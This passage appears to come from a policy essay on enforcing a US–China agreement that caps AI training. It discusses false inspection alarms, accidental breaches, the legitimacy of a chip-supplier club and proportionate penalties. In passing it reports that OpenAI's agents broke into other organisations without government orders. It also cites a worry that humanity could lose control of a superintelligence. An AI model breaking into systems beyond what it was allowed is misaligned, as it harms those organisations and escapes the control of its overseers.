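If every alarm triggered a cut-off, more than nine in ten cut-offs would punish an innocent state, and the agreement would not last through many of them.

Suppose a second team examines each alarm by a different method, wrongly confirming 5 per cent of the false alarms and correctly confirming 90 per cent of the real ones. Then 0.1 false and 0.162 real alarms remain each year, and about 62 per cent of the cut-offs are justified. However, inspectors now miss 19 per cent of real breaches instead of 10 per cent, and the second examination takes time. The figures are invented, and the results would be worse if the two methods shared a weakness. But the example shows why a single instrument reading should not be enough to trigger a serious penalty under an agreement.

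A refused inspection is a safer trigger for a penalty, because there is little doubt that it happened and the government can end the penalty by letting the inspectors in. The agreement would have to protect military secrets well enough for the government to accept inspections, for instance by allowing inspectors to measure power use without looking at the code.

Some breaches will be accidents. A company might exceed the ceiling without its government's knowledge, just as OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations without orders from Washington. States would be more likely to admit such breaches if they had a short period in which to report them and shut down the project without penalty. The United States and China could send these reports through the incident channel they agreed on in September. Bessent described it as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious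 incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Who gave the suppliers the right?

A supplier club would consist mostly of the United States and its allies, and other countries would have no say in its rules. In the September debate Fu Cong criticised "banding together into a petty us-versus-them clique" and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries. China has an obvious interest in making this argument, since such a club would weaken China. But many developing countries have made the same complaint about export controls on chemicals and nuclear technology.

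O'Keefe answers that the club would share the benefits of AI with countries that joined and followed the rules. This would give it a better claim to act for others, if the United States, its leading member, kept the promise. In November, Trump made that harder to believe by saying that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad. If he carried this out, the club would have little to offer a country in Africa or Latin America except finished services that the United States could withdraw.

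Suppliers could gain more legitimacy by letting a body with worldwide membership decide whether a state has broken the agreement, and limiting their own role to stopping deliveries. The body's finding would also help South Korea or the Netherlands defend a cut-off at home. The American government would be reluctant to accept this, because it now uses chip controls for its own commercial and military purposes and would have to keep those separate from enforcing the agreement. Otherwise China would have grounds to call every cut-off a trade measure. Its commerce ministry has already threatened countermeasures against the American chip rules of 16 November, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported.

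### When ending the agreement is the penalty

If one side's violation releases the other from every limit, a single breach could restart the race the agreement was meant to stop. A smaller response would be safer. For example, if a state trains one model at ten times the ceiling, its rival could gain the right to train one model of the same size, with all the other limits and inspections still in force. This would roughly restore the balance, but it would leave the violator no worse off than if there had been no agreement, which is the weakness Iklé identified in 1961. To deter cheating, the agreement would have to allow the injured side something extra, such as a second large run or a period in which only the violator must keep its chips switched off.

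Whether a lapse makes sense depends on what the agreement is for. If governments mainly fear that a rival will gain an advantage, each can protect itself by catching up, and its threat to do so is credible. Some supporters of an agreement instead fear that nobody will be able to control a sufficiently powerful system. According to VOA, Wang wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. If he is right, a second country that trained such a system in response would add to the danger.

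As with the ban on nerve agents, governments that share this fear would gain nothing by claiming the right to break the limits themselves. They would be unwilling to carry out that threat, and a violator might see that. They would need to threaten something they were willing to do, such as withholding chips, closing their markets to the violator's AI products or expelling its companies from shared research.
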